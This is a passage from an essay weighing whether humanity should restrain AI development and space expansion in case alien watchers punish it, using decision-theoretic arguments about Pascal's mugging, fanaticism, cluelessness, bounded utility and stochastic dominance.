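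On these assumptions, the probability that watchers would punish an expanding humanity and that restraint would prevent it is between 1 in a million and 50 in a million. The low end is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, and the high end is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5.

The range understates the uncertainty because it holds the first factor fixed. With a prior a thousand times lower than Vinding's, the product runs from about 1 in a billion to 5 in 100 million. Keeping his prior but accepting that people have seen truly unusual craft raises the product about 160-fold, to nearly 1% at the top of the range.

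Only the first factor is based on any observations. Astronomers have counted planets, and decades of searching have turned up no clear sign of anyone, but getting from those facts to 0.001 still takes judgement. There is no evidence for the probability that watchers would punish expansion. In the games, a strike could be rational under some assumptions and pointless under others, and no one has observed an alien civilization to learn which assumptions hold. Existing observations are as consistent with a one-in-a-million chance of punishment as with a chance of one half. There is also no evidence for the probability that restraint would avert the harm.

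## Does the risk favour restraint, or speed and expansion?

A small probability of a large loss is a reason to act only if we can tell which action lowers the danger. So far we have considered restraint as the precaution, but some writers with the same worry recommend building advanced AI sooner and settling other stars before anyone else does.

### Opposite advice from the same fear

Naudé's game ended with Earth keeping silent, but he argues that speeding up AI development may be a wise precaution. He reasons that an extraterrestrial AI may eventually destroy humanity if it has no comparable AI, and that having one would give humanity at least a small chance of survival. He also wants high and sustainable economic growth, because a poor civilization cannot build starships, and he compares a civilization that stalls to Easter Island, whose people could no longer build ocean-going canoes.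 Yet he ends by repeating Baum and colleagues' advice not to look expansive, and he suggests radio silence as well.

Humanity could perhaps combine restraint with expansion by growing quietly now and expanding later. Naudé cites Anders Sandberg's argument that the civilization with the most resources completely pre-empts the other, which is a reason to delay expansion until one is strong. But a watcher in the Solar System would see the growth anyway, and a nervous watcher would expect an enemy to build up silently for a long time before expanding suddenly.

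The case for hurrying is also weak on Naudé's own timescale. He cites an estimate that humanity should meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. Suppose the civilization is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, and hurrying would give humanity adequate defences 50 years sooner. Hurrying then helps only if the civilization arrives during those 50 years, a 1 in 10 million chance. If hurrying raises the chance of a fatal mistake with AI by more than that, it makes humanity less safe. Against a watcher that is already here and millions of years ahead, 50 years would make little difference unless humanity was about to catch up.

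Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, treat expansion as self-defence. In a passage that Naudé quotes, they argue that even a peaceful species with no wish to leave home should expect an aggressive one to evolve somewhere. If the peaceful species stays put, others may take the resources around it and eventually overcome it.

Miller and Felton describe what aliens would do, but humanity could also reason that expansion brings safety. So could every other civilization, and one that expands for safety looks to its neighbours like the aggressor they fear. The argument also implies a Galaxy full of civilizations that have spread for safety, which is not what astronomers see. Either the Galaxy has very few civilizations, or something has outweighed this reason to expand.

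Bostrom gives a different reason for not waiting too long. The cosmic host he describes may be unable to reach our part of the universe, and humans don't know its norms and have little power to act on them. A superintelligence would understand those norms better and be more able to act on them, so the host may want humanity to build one. An AI loyal to the host would pose little threat to it, because the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

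A delay of a century would probably matter little in itself to such a host, but Bostrom thinks it would mind a delay that made it more likely that nobody ever built superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer a year ahead of its competitors stops to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause has a natural limit because the others will catch up. In the other, world leaders ban running advanced AI everywhere. The ban is more likely to become permanent, because support for it could harden while it lasted and the agencies enforcing it could gain power.

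Bostrom suggests that the host may prefer humanity to solve alignment before building superintelligence, if waiting doesn't much raise the risk of never building it. Human values are fairly easy to satisfy on a cosmic scale, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and that would make an AI with human values easier for the host to live alongside. But Bostrom also describes a case where the host would prefer alignment to fail, because failed alignment tends to produce AIs that all share one goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs and would gain another ally.

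Vinding suggests that humans might influence watchers who are already near Earth, and far too strong to fight, by changing what they expect of other civilizations. The watchers might put slightly more weight on future conflict with other expanders if humans prepared for war, and slightly less if humans cooperated. Vinding thinks it is "hardly clear" that humans should encourage cooperation, because if the civilizations farther away are much worse than the ones near Earth, it might be better for the near ones to arm themselves.

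### Four kinds of watcher

An invented example shows how much the advice depends on who is watching. Suppose that there is a watcher and that it is one of four kinds:

- A *punisher* attacks civilizations that expand and leaves the rest alone.
- An *exterminator* attacks any rising civilization, whether it expands or not.
- A *rival* takes whatever nobody defends.
- A *patron* wants superintelligence soon and gives less protection to civilizations that put it off.

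The example leaves out a watcher that only studies humanity, because it would do the same whatever humanity chose.

Humanity can hold back, by delaying advanced AI and staying in the Solar System, or press on, by building advanced AI quickly and expanding. Pressing on helps against an exterminator because scattered settlements are harder to wipe out, and against a rival because humanity can defend more of what it wants to keep. The table gives each watcher a share of the probability and an invented chance that humanity loses everything under each policy.

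| Watcher | Share of the probability | Chance of loss if humanity holds back | Chance of loss if humanity presses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Exterminator | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Rival | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Patron | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| All four, weighted by share | 100% | 40% | 40% |

With these shares, the two policies are equally dangerous. If the punisher's share rises to 32% and the rival's falls to 28%, holding back becomes safer, with a 38.8% chance of loss against 40.4% for pressing on. If those shares are swapped, pressing on becomes safer, with a 39.6% chance of loss against 41.2% for holding back.

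Nobody can tell whether a punisher should be given a probability of 28% or 32%, but the difference determines whether restraint saves or loses lives. In either case, if there is one chance in 1,000 that any of the four is present, the gap of 1.6 percentage points amounts to an expected 128,000 of the 8 billion people now alive.

The answer also depends on how dangerous each watcher is. If the other three keep their relative shares, holding back is safer once the punisher's share passes 30%. That threshold drops to 18% if a punisher always destroys a civilization that expands, and rises to 46% if it does so a quarter of the time.

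As a compromise, humanity could build advanced AI quickly and stay home, which is roughly what Naudé's advice amounts to for now. Suppose this leaves the danger from an exterminator at 90%, cuts the danger from a rival to 45% because AI improves humanity's defences, and satisfies the patron as well as pressing on would. With the shares in the table, the overall chance of loss is then 33.5%, lower than under either of the other policies. But a punisher might object to superintelligence itself, as the hidden machines in Turchin's scenario do. If it attacked a quarter of the civilizations that built superintelligence, the compromise's chance of loss would rise to 41%, the highest of the three.

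### The many-gods objection

Pascal's Wager has the same difficulty. Pascal argued that a person should bet on God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring infinite happiness. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible and might want something else. Diderot remarked that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well, and one can imagine a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe for the sake of a prize. When the rewards are infinite, every act with any chance of winning one has the same infinite expected value, so nobody can use expected value to choose between gods.

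Losing humanity is a finite loss, at least if one counts only people now alive, so opposing watchers cancel only when their shares and dangers balance. A defender of Pascal can reply that some gods are more probable than others, and that a god with centuries of testimony deserves more credence than one a philosopher invented for the sake of argument. A similar reply would save the case for restraint if the punisher were more probable than its competitors, but so far it isn't. The arguments for all four watchers rest only on reasoning about what a powerful stranger would want, and no one has heard from any of them.

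### Cluelessness

Philosophers use *cluelessness* to mean having no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's overall consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a simple kind from a complex one. In simple cluelessness, the consequences are unknown but the evidence is symmetrical. For example, conceiving a child on Tuesday instead of Wednesday may change all of later history, but nobody has more reason to expect a disaster from one day than from the other. Greaves argues that we can reasonably treat such effects as equally likely to be good or bad, so they drop out of the decision.

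Cluelessness is complex when there are real arguments on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. A watcher that punishes launches on Tuesdays is a simple case, because a watcher that punishes launches on Wednesdays is just as plausible. The punisher and the rival are a complex case, because the argument about the punisher concerns rules and the fear of growth, the argument about the rival concerns competition for resources, and there is no evident reason to give them equal weight. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, even the Tuesday watcher is harder to dismiss than it looks.

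One response is to estimate everything anyway and choose the option with the best expected outcome. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports that Greaves thinks this response may be correct but wants to explore alternatives, while Mogensen calls it naive. Mogensen denies that one probability, or even one probability distribution, can reasonably sum up such deep uncertainty. Greaves and Mogensen both consider *imprecise credences*, which replace a single probability with a range.

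Suppose the punisher's share lies between 20% and 40%, and the other three divide the rest in the same proportions as before. Pressing on is safer by about 7 percentage points if the share is 20%, and holding back is safer by about 7 if it is 40%. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines this kind of uncertainty with the *maximality rule*. The rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so here it permits both policies.

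This differs from a tie, in which any small advantage would decide the question. If the punisher's share is exactly 30% and holding back has some unrelated benefit that lowers the danger by one percentage point, humanity should hold back. If the share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the same benefit does not decide the question, because pressing on is still safer at the lower end of the range.

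Speculation about watchers need not be paralysing, because the figures above assume that a watcher is present. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, a difference of 7 percentage points shrinks to about 1 in 14,000. Any other consideration that changes humanity's chance of survival by more than this would settle the choice at every share in the range. The risk that the AI is misaligned is one such consideration in deciding how fast to build superintelligence. With Vinding's probability of 1 in 6, for a world in which people have seen truly unusual craft, the threshold rises to about 1.2 percentage points, and far fewer considerations would exceed it.

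*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a reply to work by Clifton and DiGiovanni, argues that probabilities become less reasonable gradually, with no sharp line between those one may hold and those one may not. What the maximality rule permits can therefore depend on an arbitrary boundary. In the example, a range from 29% to 40% permits both policies, while a range from 31% to 40% requires humanity to hold back. Without a reason to start the range at 29% rather than 31%, we can't tell whether restraint is optional or required.

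Effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have. Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory supports their usual priorities while also giving serious weight to the far future and accounting for how uncertain we are. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* objects that he still understates the uncertainty, because he leaves out aliens and considerations nobody has thought of yet.

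Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 work on *unawareness* concerns considerations nobody has thought of. People cannot list all the outcomes that matter, and they can describe many of those they do list only very vaguely. Anyone who assigns a range of probabilities to four watchers still assumes that the important watchers are on the list. The list may omit one that judges young civilizations by how they treat other animals, or one with a motive humans have no concept for, and adding it could move the advice either way. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of ignorance should often leave us unable to say which of two acts is better for the world as a whole.

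DiGiovanni's argument is a strong one against anyone who claims to know that restraint would appease the watchers. But every act, even a donation to buy mosquito nets, has consequences that nobody has imagined, so unawareness gives no special reason to worry about watchers. Anyone who accepts DiGiovanni's conclusion and still has to choose will need to rely on consequences that are easier to foresee.

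### If watchers are near, why is the Galaxy untouched?

Robin Hanson, the economist who led the work on grabby civilizations, gives the best reason to think that the four watchers don't cancel out. In *UFOs*, he lists four explanations for a universe that looks dead. Aliens may be too rare to be near, or common but unable to travel or make big visible changes. They may be common, travel everywhere and enforce rules against such changes. Or they may arise rarely but in small clumps, with the first in each clump able to control the others.

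Only the last two put aliens near Earth, and Hanson prefers the clumps because they need a smaller conspiracy. He imagines that life began on one planet and drifting rocks carried it to the cluster of young stars where the Sun formed. The stars later moved apart, and a civilization arose around one of them millions of years before ours. It sought out the other stars from the cluster to see what had developed there.

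Such a civilization has had ample time to fill the Galaxy and hasn't. In *Explaining all the weird UFO aliens*, Hanson argues that either no part of it has ever wanted to colonize, or it has agreed on a rule against colonization and enforces it. He doubts that a civilization with many independent parts could agree on such a rule, so he expects it to act as a single body on colonization. Many humans want to colonize space and would probably break the rule in much less than a million years, which gives the civilization a reason to come here. Since it hasn't destroyed or conquered humanity, Hanson infers that it would rather have humans obey voluntarily, with force in reserve.

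The argument needs only watchers near Earth and a Galaxy that looks untouched, not that any UFO is an alien craft, and it would greatly shift the shares in the four-watcher example. A rival that had been nearby for millions of years would probably have taken everything by now, and an exterminator would probably have killed us. Suppose an untouched Galaxy with humanity still alive would be 50% likely if the nearby watcher were a punisher, 30% if it were a patron, 5% if it were an exterminator and 2% if it were a rival. Bayes' theorem then raises the punisher's share from 30% to 66% and the patron's from 20% to 27%, while the exterminator's falls to 4% and the rival's to 3%. The chance of loss becomes 11% if humanity holds back and 40% if it presses on. The conditional probabilities are guesses, but their order is plausible, and small changes to them would not reverse the advice to hold back.

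This reasoning does not work for distant civilizations. If a rival were going to set out from another galaxy tomorrow, the sky would be as quiet today as if there were no rival, so an untouched Galaxy is no reason to think such a rival less likely.

A quiet watcher isn't necessarily enforcing a rule. Hanson's alternative is that no part of the civilization wants to colonize. This seems unlikely if its members vary as humans do, because one ambitious group would be enough to start colonizing. It is more plausible for a machine civilization whose parts all have the same goals. Naudé cites Lampton's suggestion that advanced societies may stay home because they can study the Galaxy with remote sensors and make whatever they want from local materials. Such a civilization might not object to human expansion.

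The watchers could also be Vinding's naturalists, who have reason to stay hidden to avoid disturbing their subjects. That explains why a watcher would hide near Earth better than it explains why the rest of the Galaxy looks empty, unless the watcher also hides its large projects from humans. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that nearly any rational agent would want to preserve itself and acquire resources, and would therefore have reason to gather strategic information and remove threats to its existence. A watcher with those aims would need no rule and would attack only what it considered dangerous, which could be an AI on Earth as easily as a probe leaving it.

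Alternatively, the watchers may have spread across the Galaxy inconspicuously to avoid provoking others. Hanson would then be mistaking a habit of concealment for a ban on expansion. The watchers might not mind if humans expanded as discreetly as they did, but they might object to conspicuous expansion if it drew attention to them.

A reader commenting on *Explaining all the weird UFO aliens* suggests that any craft here may be old survey probes that nobody controls, in which case no one would be deciding whether to punish anyone.

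In *On UFO as aliens priors*, Hanson (2021) gives at least a 10% chance that an older civilization, if one exists nearby, keeps itself from expanding, tries to stop related civilizations from expanding, and came here long ago to enforce this. That estimate seems high, since all three claims must be true. Another reader objects that if we have no idea what aliens want, any particular behaviour should be very improbable, because they could choose from an enormous number. This objection is stronger against detailed stories about UFOs than against a rule limiting expansion, since many different motives could lead to such a rule. But Hanson also writes that we shouldn't feel very confident in predicting the behaviour of "a completely alien civilization", and that caution applies to inferring its laws too.

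Few of these other explanations favour pressing on. Most describe a watcher that doesn't care whether humanity expands, which reduces the chance of punishment but gives no reason to launch probes. So if we consider only watchers near Earth, and only the question of expansion, the evidence leans toward restraint. It leans much less if Hanson is right that the enforcers are reluctant to kill. With the same updated shares, if a punisher would stop most expansions by blocking the probes and would destroy only 5% of the civilizations that launched them, pressing on has a 9.9% chance of loss, slightly below the 10.9% for holding back. Building advanced AI soon but staying home, the compromise, has a 7.8% chance, provided that the punisher doesn't object to the AI. It might not, because the rule Hanson infers is against colonizing and making big visible changes, and a superintelligence that stays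 on Earth might do neither.

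## Should a tiny probability of an enormous loss decide the matter?

Suppose watchers near Earth are more likely to punish expansion than restraint, so the risk favours restraint. On the illustrative figures above, there is a chance of between 1 and 50 in a million that expansion would bring a punishment that restraint would have averted. Many people would ignore a chance that small, but on expected value a large enough loss would make it outweigh almost anything else.

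### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a vast number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can make up for any amount of doubt by threatening more people, and very large numbers are easy to name. In Yudkowsky's notation, a few symbols can stand for a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion layers high, and the stranger's number is far larger than that.

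Yudkowsky was thinking about formal versions of Occam's razor, in which hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them are less probable. A short program can produce an enormous number, so the threatened loss can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. If an AI followed the formula without such doubts, tiny differences between the probabilities of outlandish scenarios could govern everything it did.

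Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward, which Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) gives as 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks he has one chance in 10 quadrillion of getting it, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet. Pascal's Wager depended on an infinite reward, but this mugger says his powers are finite.

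Pascal's natural defence is that bigger promises are less believable. In the dialogue, he allows one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would come back with 100 livres, and much less for 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, remarks that the mugger doesn't object. For the defence to work, Pascal's credence must fall at least as fast as the promise grows, so he can give the 20,000 livres at most one chance in 200,000. That seems right for a stranger in an alley, but it is hard to show that credence must keep falling that fast for every number a mugger could name. In Russell's sequel, a friend advises Pascal to also allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

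### What a fanatic believes

In decision theory, *fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a good outcome can be better than a certain smaller good, if the outcome is good enough. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that getting *V* with that probability, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain.

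*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) separately states a version of fanaticism for losses, which is the one that bears on watching civilizations. On this version, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite loss such that bearing the first for certain is better than running that risk of the second.

Fanatics believe that, for any given probability and sure cost, some loss would be large enough to outweigh the cost. They don't have to believe that every enormous loss would be. If we fix the loss as the end of humanity and the cost as giving up other stars, even a fanatic would launch the probes if the probability of that loss were low enough.

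### The devil's trades

Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though few people find it attractive. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking.

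| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades the person has given up a certain year for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond:

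- *Recklessness* is accepting that the last ticket is better than the first. It is nearly the same view as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- *Timidity* is refusing a trade somewhere along the way, which means holding that a tiny drop in probability can outweigh any increase in the payoff, however large.
- Giving up *transitivity* is holding that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

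The same series of trades applies to losses. A guaranteed year of suffering seems better than a 0.999 probability of 10 years, which seems better than a 0.998 probability of 100 years. By the end of the series, one should accept a guaranteed year of suffering to avoid a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

Accepting the devil's trades doesn't commit anyone to restraint in space. When the chance has dropped to one in a million, the low end of the range for watchers, the payoff in the story has grown to 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ years. Bostrom's estimate, which Russell quotes, is that the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10²³ people. The trades show that some loss would be large enough to justify restraint at those odds, but the end of humanity might be much too small. To judge a loss of that size, we have to know how much larger a loss must be to make up for a given drop in probability.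 Under expected value, doubling the loss makes up for halving the probability, but a person could accept every one of the trades without agreeing to that.

### What each answer costs

Beckstead and Thomas think timid people end up with strange preferences even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose someone thinks 10 billion more years of happy life are about as valuable as any number of years could be. One coin toss gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. This person must prefer the first toss, because the added second of misery counts for more than all the happy years beyond 10 billion.

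Timidity can also make choices on Earth depend on what happens in other galaxies. If the value of good lives levels off as their number grows, and enough good lives have already existed far away, then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses even less plausible, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

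Recklessness has its own problems. Reckless people who think an infinite reward is possible, however unlikely, must prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that no infinite reward is possible. If they were reckless, they would probably use almost all their resources to look for one, even though they could build a utopia instead. Such planners would hardly care about losing a finite human future to watchers, and would want to know whether restraint or expansion gave better odds of an infinite reward.

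A person who finds timidity more convincing may still have to act recklessly. Suppose she gives a little credence to a moral theory on which value has no upper limit, handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, and follows her theories wherever they all agree. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by John Harsanyi to show that her own utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of them has no upper limit, the sum has none either, however small that theory's weight. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most probable, but then a theory to which she gives 49% credence might have no influence on her choices.

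### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's intuition favours the malaria charity, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

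His most original argument uses uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley. An opponent of fanaticism ranks some long shot no higher than some sure benefit, however large the prize. But the total value of each outcome also includes the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley, which nobody knows exactly and neither option affects. If this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, and the prize is large enough, the long shot has at least as good a chance as the sure benefit of bringing the total above any given level, and a better chance for some levels. The principle of *stochastic dominance* then implies that the long shot is better.

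But the opponent also knows that if he spent years digging and learned exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, he would rank the long shot no higher than the sure benefit, whatever he found. He must therefore prefer the long shot now, knowing that he would drop that preference if he knew more. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell isn't persuaded. He starts with Beckstead and Thomas's complaint about distant galaxies, which depends on *separability*, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we add the same far-off prospect to both. He shows that separability leads to a contradiction when only the number of happy lives matters.

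Suppose you flip a coin until it lands heads. Gamble W creates 2 happy lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer for each outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is therefore better than either, and by separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there.

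Russell then links X and Y with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each gamble's probabilities are unchanged, but together the two now always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Two copies of W do the same, so they would have to be better than themselves.

The contradiction arises only with gambles whose prizes have no upper limit, and fanatics are committed to the value of such prizes. Russell reports that fanaticism also conflicts with the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument, that we should judge now as we know we would judge after learning more. Restricted versions of both principles still support fanaticism, and Russell says he doesn't know whether it is true. His uncertainty seems fair, and it means we shouldn't dismiss fanaticism, which has considerable support, or make it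 our only reason for giving up expansion into space.

### The same future on both sides

Even a convinced fanatic need not favour restraint, because expansion has enormous stakes too. Russell discusses Bostrom's 2003 argument for ensuring that humanity settles as much of the habitable universe as possible. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, a reduction of one part in 10²⁴ in the risk that humanity loses this future is worth more than saving 100,000 lives.

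Let *F* be the value of a future in which humanity expands and nobody attacks it, and *H* the value of one in which humanity stays in the Solar System for good. Let *r* be the probability that expansion brings an attack that restraint would have averted, and suppose that such an attack destroys everything. Expansion is then worth (1 − *r*)*F* and restraint is worth *H*, so restraint is better only if *H* ÷ *F* is greater than 1 − *r*. If *r* is 50 in a million, staying in the Solar System would have to be worth more than 99.995% as much as expanding without being attacked. If *r* is 1 in a million, that threshold rises to 99.9999%.

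The size of the future doesn't affect this result. If both futures are a trillion times more valuable than we thought, *F* and *H* each grow a trillionfold and their ratio stays the same. Anyone who argues for permanent restraint because trillions of people might never live without it has to explain why most of them would still live if humanity stayed home.

A temporary delay sacrifices much less. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, waiting a century uses up one ten-millionth of that time, which is less than *r* even at the low end of the range. But watchers who object to probes now would probably still object in a hundred years, so the delay averts the harm only if humanity learns something useful in the meantime. If the chance of that is one in ten, then at the low end the expected benefit of the delay is about equal to the loss from waiting.

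Misaligned AI threatens the same future. A fanatic deciding what an alignment researcher should work on would therefore compare only how much each kind of work changes the probability of losing that future. Its value appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out again.

### Ignoring small probabilities

People who reject fanaticism need another way to handle small chances. An old proposal is to treat chances below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon set his threshold at one in 10,000.

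Nicholas Smith (2014) argued that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so if we may ignore outcomes with zero probability, we may also ignore those with probabilities close enough to zero. He seems to prefer a cut-off that varies with the decision. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off would need the same tolerance, so if we may ignore anything below some small probability, we may also ignore anything below twice that probability, then three times, and eventually everything.

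Bradley Monton (2019) argued that maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, but a person lives only once and makes too few choices to expect a very improbable gain. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral choices, so their results can average out. This reply is weaker when the risk is retaliation by watching civilizations, because humanity can lose its whole future only once and nobody else's good luck would restore it, although a civilization elsewhere might do well.

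Whether Buffon's threshold lets us ignore the danger from watchers depends on which probability we test. Vinding's probability that watchers are near Earth is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold and so too high to ignore. But we could ignore the danger if we tested the probability that restraint would avert a punishment, which is at most 50 in a million, or half the threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem is general. If someone offers a one-in-two chance of ten happy years, we can treat the ten years as a single outcome or as millions of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. We could likewise divide an attack by watchers into separate outcomes by date and weapon, until each was too improbable to count. Or we could group it with pandemics, asteroids and misaligned AI as a single outcome, human extinction, with a total probability well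 above one in 10,000.

Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith that people who neglect small probabilities could end up taking enormous risks for very little gain. Suppose humanity launches 100,000 probes, and each launch has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of provoking an attack. Someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore the risk at every launch, even though the chance that at least one launch provokes an attack is over 99%.

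According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen accepts that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging. But Kosonen argues that it does not defeat the case for longtermism, the view that our choices matter most for their effect on the far future.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call *tail discounting*, though they don't endorse it. It ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and uses both extremes only to break ties. With Buffon's figure, the lower extreme is the worst ten-thousandth. Suppose humanity already has a 1% chance of dying out from other causes. Extinction is then far too probable to fit inside the worst ten-thousandth, so an extra one-in-a-million chance of it counts in full. The best version of the threshold view therefore gives no reason to ignore watchers who would kill everyone.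 Its main weakness is that, close to the threshold, it can rank a chance of saving one life above a chance, smaller by a few trillionths of a percent, of saving 10⁸⁰ lives.

### Bounded utility

We can also avoid fanaticism by denying that value, or the utility we assign to it, can grow without limit. Suppose that the utility of *N* happy lives is *N* ÷ (*N* + *K*), which approaches 1 as *N* grows but never reaches it. *K* sets how soon utility levels off. A billion years on Earth with 100 million births a year would give 10¹⁷ lives. If *K* is 10¹², those lives already provide 99.999% of the greatest possible utility, so settling the Galaxy can add almost nothing.

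Permanent restraint is then better than expansion if *r* is above about 10 in a million, which is within the range for watchers. Bounding utility usually weakens arguments from tiny probabilities, but here it strengthens one because it lowers the value of expanding much more than the value of surviving. But the result depends heavily on *K*, and there is no evident way to decide which *K* is right. If *K* is 10¹⁵, restraint is better only if *r* is above about 1%.

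Beckstead and Thomas's point about distant galaxies is an even bigger problem here, because retaliation requires watchers. If their civilization contains 10²⁰ happy lives and *K* is 10¹², utility is within one hundred-millionth of its maximum even without humanity. Losing humanity could lower it by no more than that, so a person with this utility function would have almost no reason to prevent the attack. She could avoid this result by counting only human lives, but she would have to explain why aliens' happiness doesn't matter.

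### Stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney proposes a weaker standard, under which a rational person must prefer one option to another only when the first stochastically dominates the second. This means that the first option is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Expansion gives a better chance of an enormous future, while permanent restraint gives a slightly better chance of avoiding extinction. Neither dominates, so a rational person may choose either.

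The rule becomes more demanding once we include our uncertainty about the rest of the universe. A sure benefit of one life raises the total by only one, which barely changes the chance of reaching any given total when the background is very uncertain, while a long shot can raise the total past almost any level. Wilkinson shows this for a background that follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. If the spread of the background is at least the sure benefit divided by the small probability, the long shot dominates when its prize is large enough. For a sure benefit of one life and a one-in-a-million chance, a spread of a million lives is enough.

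Nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are, so our actual uncertainty could easily be wider than that. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks this uncertainty justifies many long shots with probabilities of at least one in a billion. The whole range for *r* is above one in a billion, so the rule could require a minor precaution against watchers. That doesn't mean it would require humanity to stay home, since staying home would sacrifice a future as large as the one it protected.

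The main objection is that the rule's requirements depend on how uncertain we are about places we can't affect. If astronomers found out how many planets are inhabited, a precaution the rule had required might become optional, even if they learned nothing about the danger to Earth.

### Punishments worse than extinction

The worst outcome considered so far is the loss of the human future, but watchers might keep people alive to make them suffer. Let the value of that outcome be −*S*, and let *r* now be the probability that expansion would cause it and restraint would prevent it. Restraint is better if *r*(*F* + *S*) is greater than *F* − *H*. Suppose a future at home is worth half as much as a future among the stars. For restraint to be better, the suffering must then be more than about 500,000 times as bad as the expanded future is good if *r* is one in a million, and more than about 500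 million times as bad if *r* is one in a billion.

The size of the human future no longer limits the loss, so for any *r* above zero, a fanatic must accept that some amount of suffering would justify restraint. Bounded utility is harder to accept here because, as Beckstead and Thomas argue, an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to become less bad as the years add up. Tail discounting would remove this outcome from the decision if the total probability of all such fates were below the threshold.

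A better reply is that torture is a much less likely response than destruction. A watcher that wanted to prevent an attack or enforce a rule would only have to destroy the probes or the people who launched them. Torture might serve as a deterrent, but it can't deter humanity, which has heard no threat. The remaining motives are cruelty and a wish to frighten some other civilization, and there is no evidence of either. The opposite choice also risks fates of this kind. A misaligned AI might inflict one, as might a conqueror that found humanity undefended or, as the many-gods objection would suggest, a watcher that punished the timid. The fanatic then has to compare two tiny probabilities without evidence of which is greater, and making *S* larger on both sides doesn't help her.

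### When the worry is Pascalian

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that the term requires a very small probability as well as very high stakes, and that people sometimes misapply it to high stakes of any probability. High stakes alone therefore don't make a concern about watchers a Pascal's mugging. The entry compares efforts to prevent human extinction with voting, where the chance of deciding an election is small but few people think it irrational to take part. A small chance alone isn't enough either. A short drive has less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and it still makes sense to fasten a seat belt.

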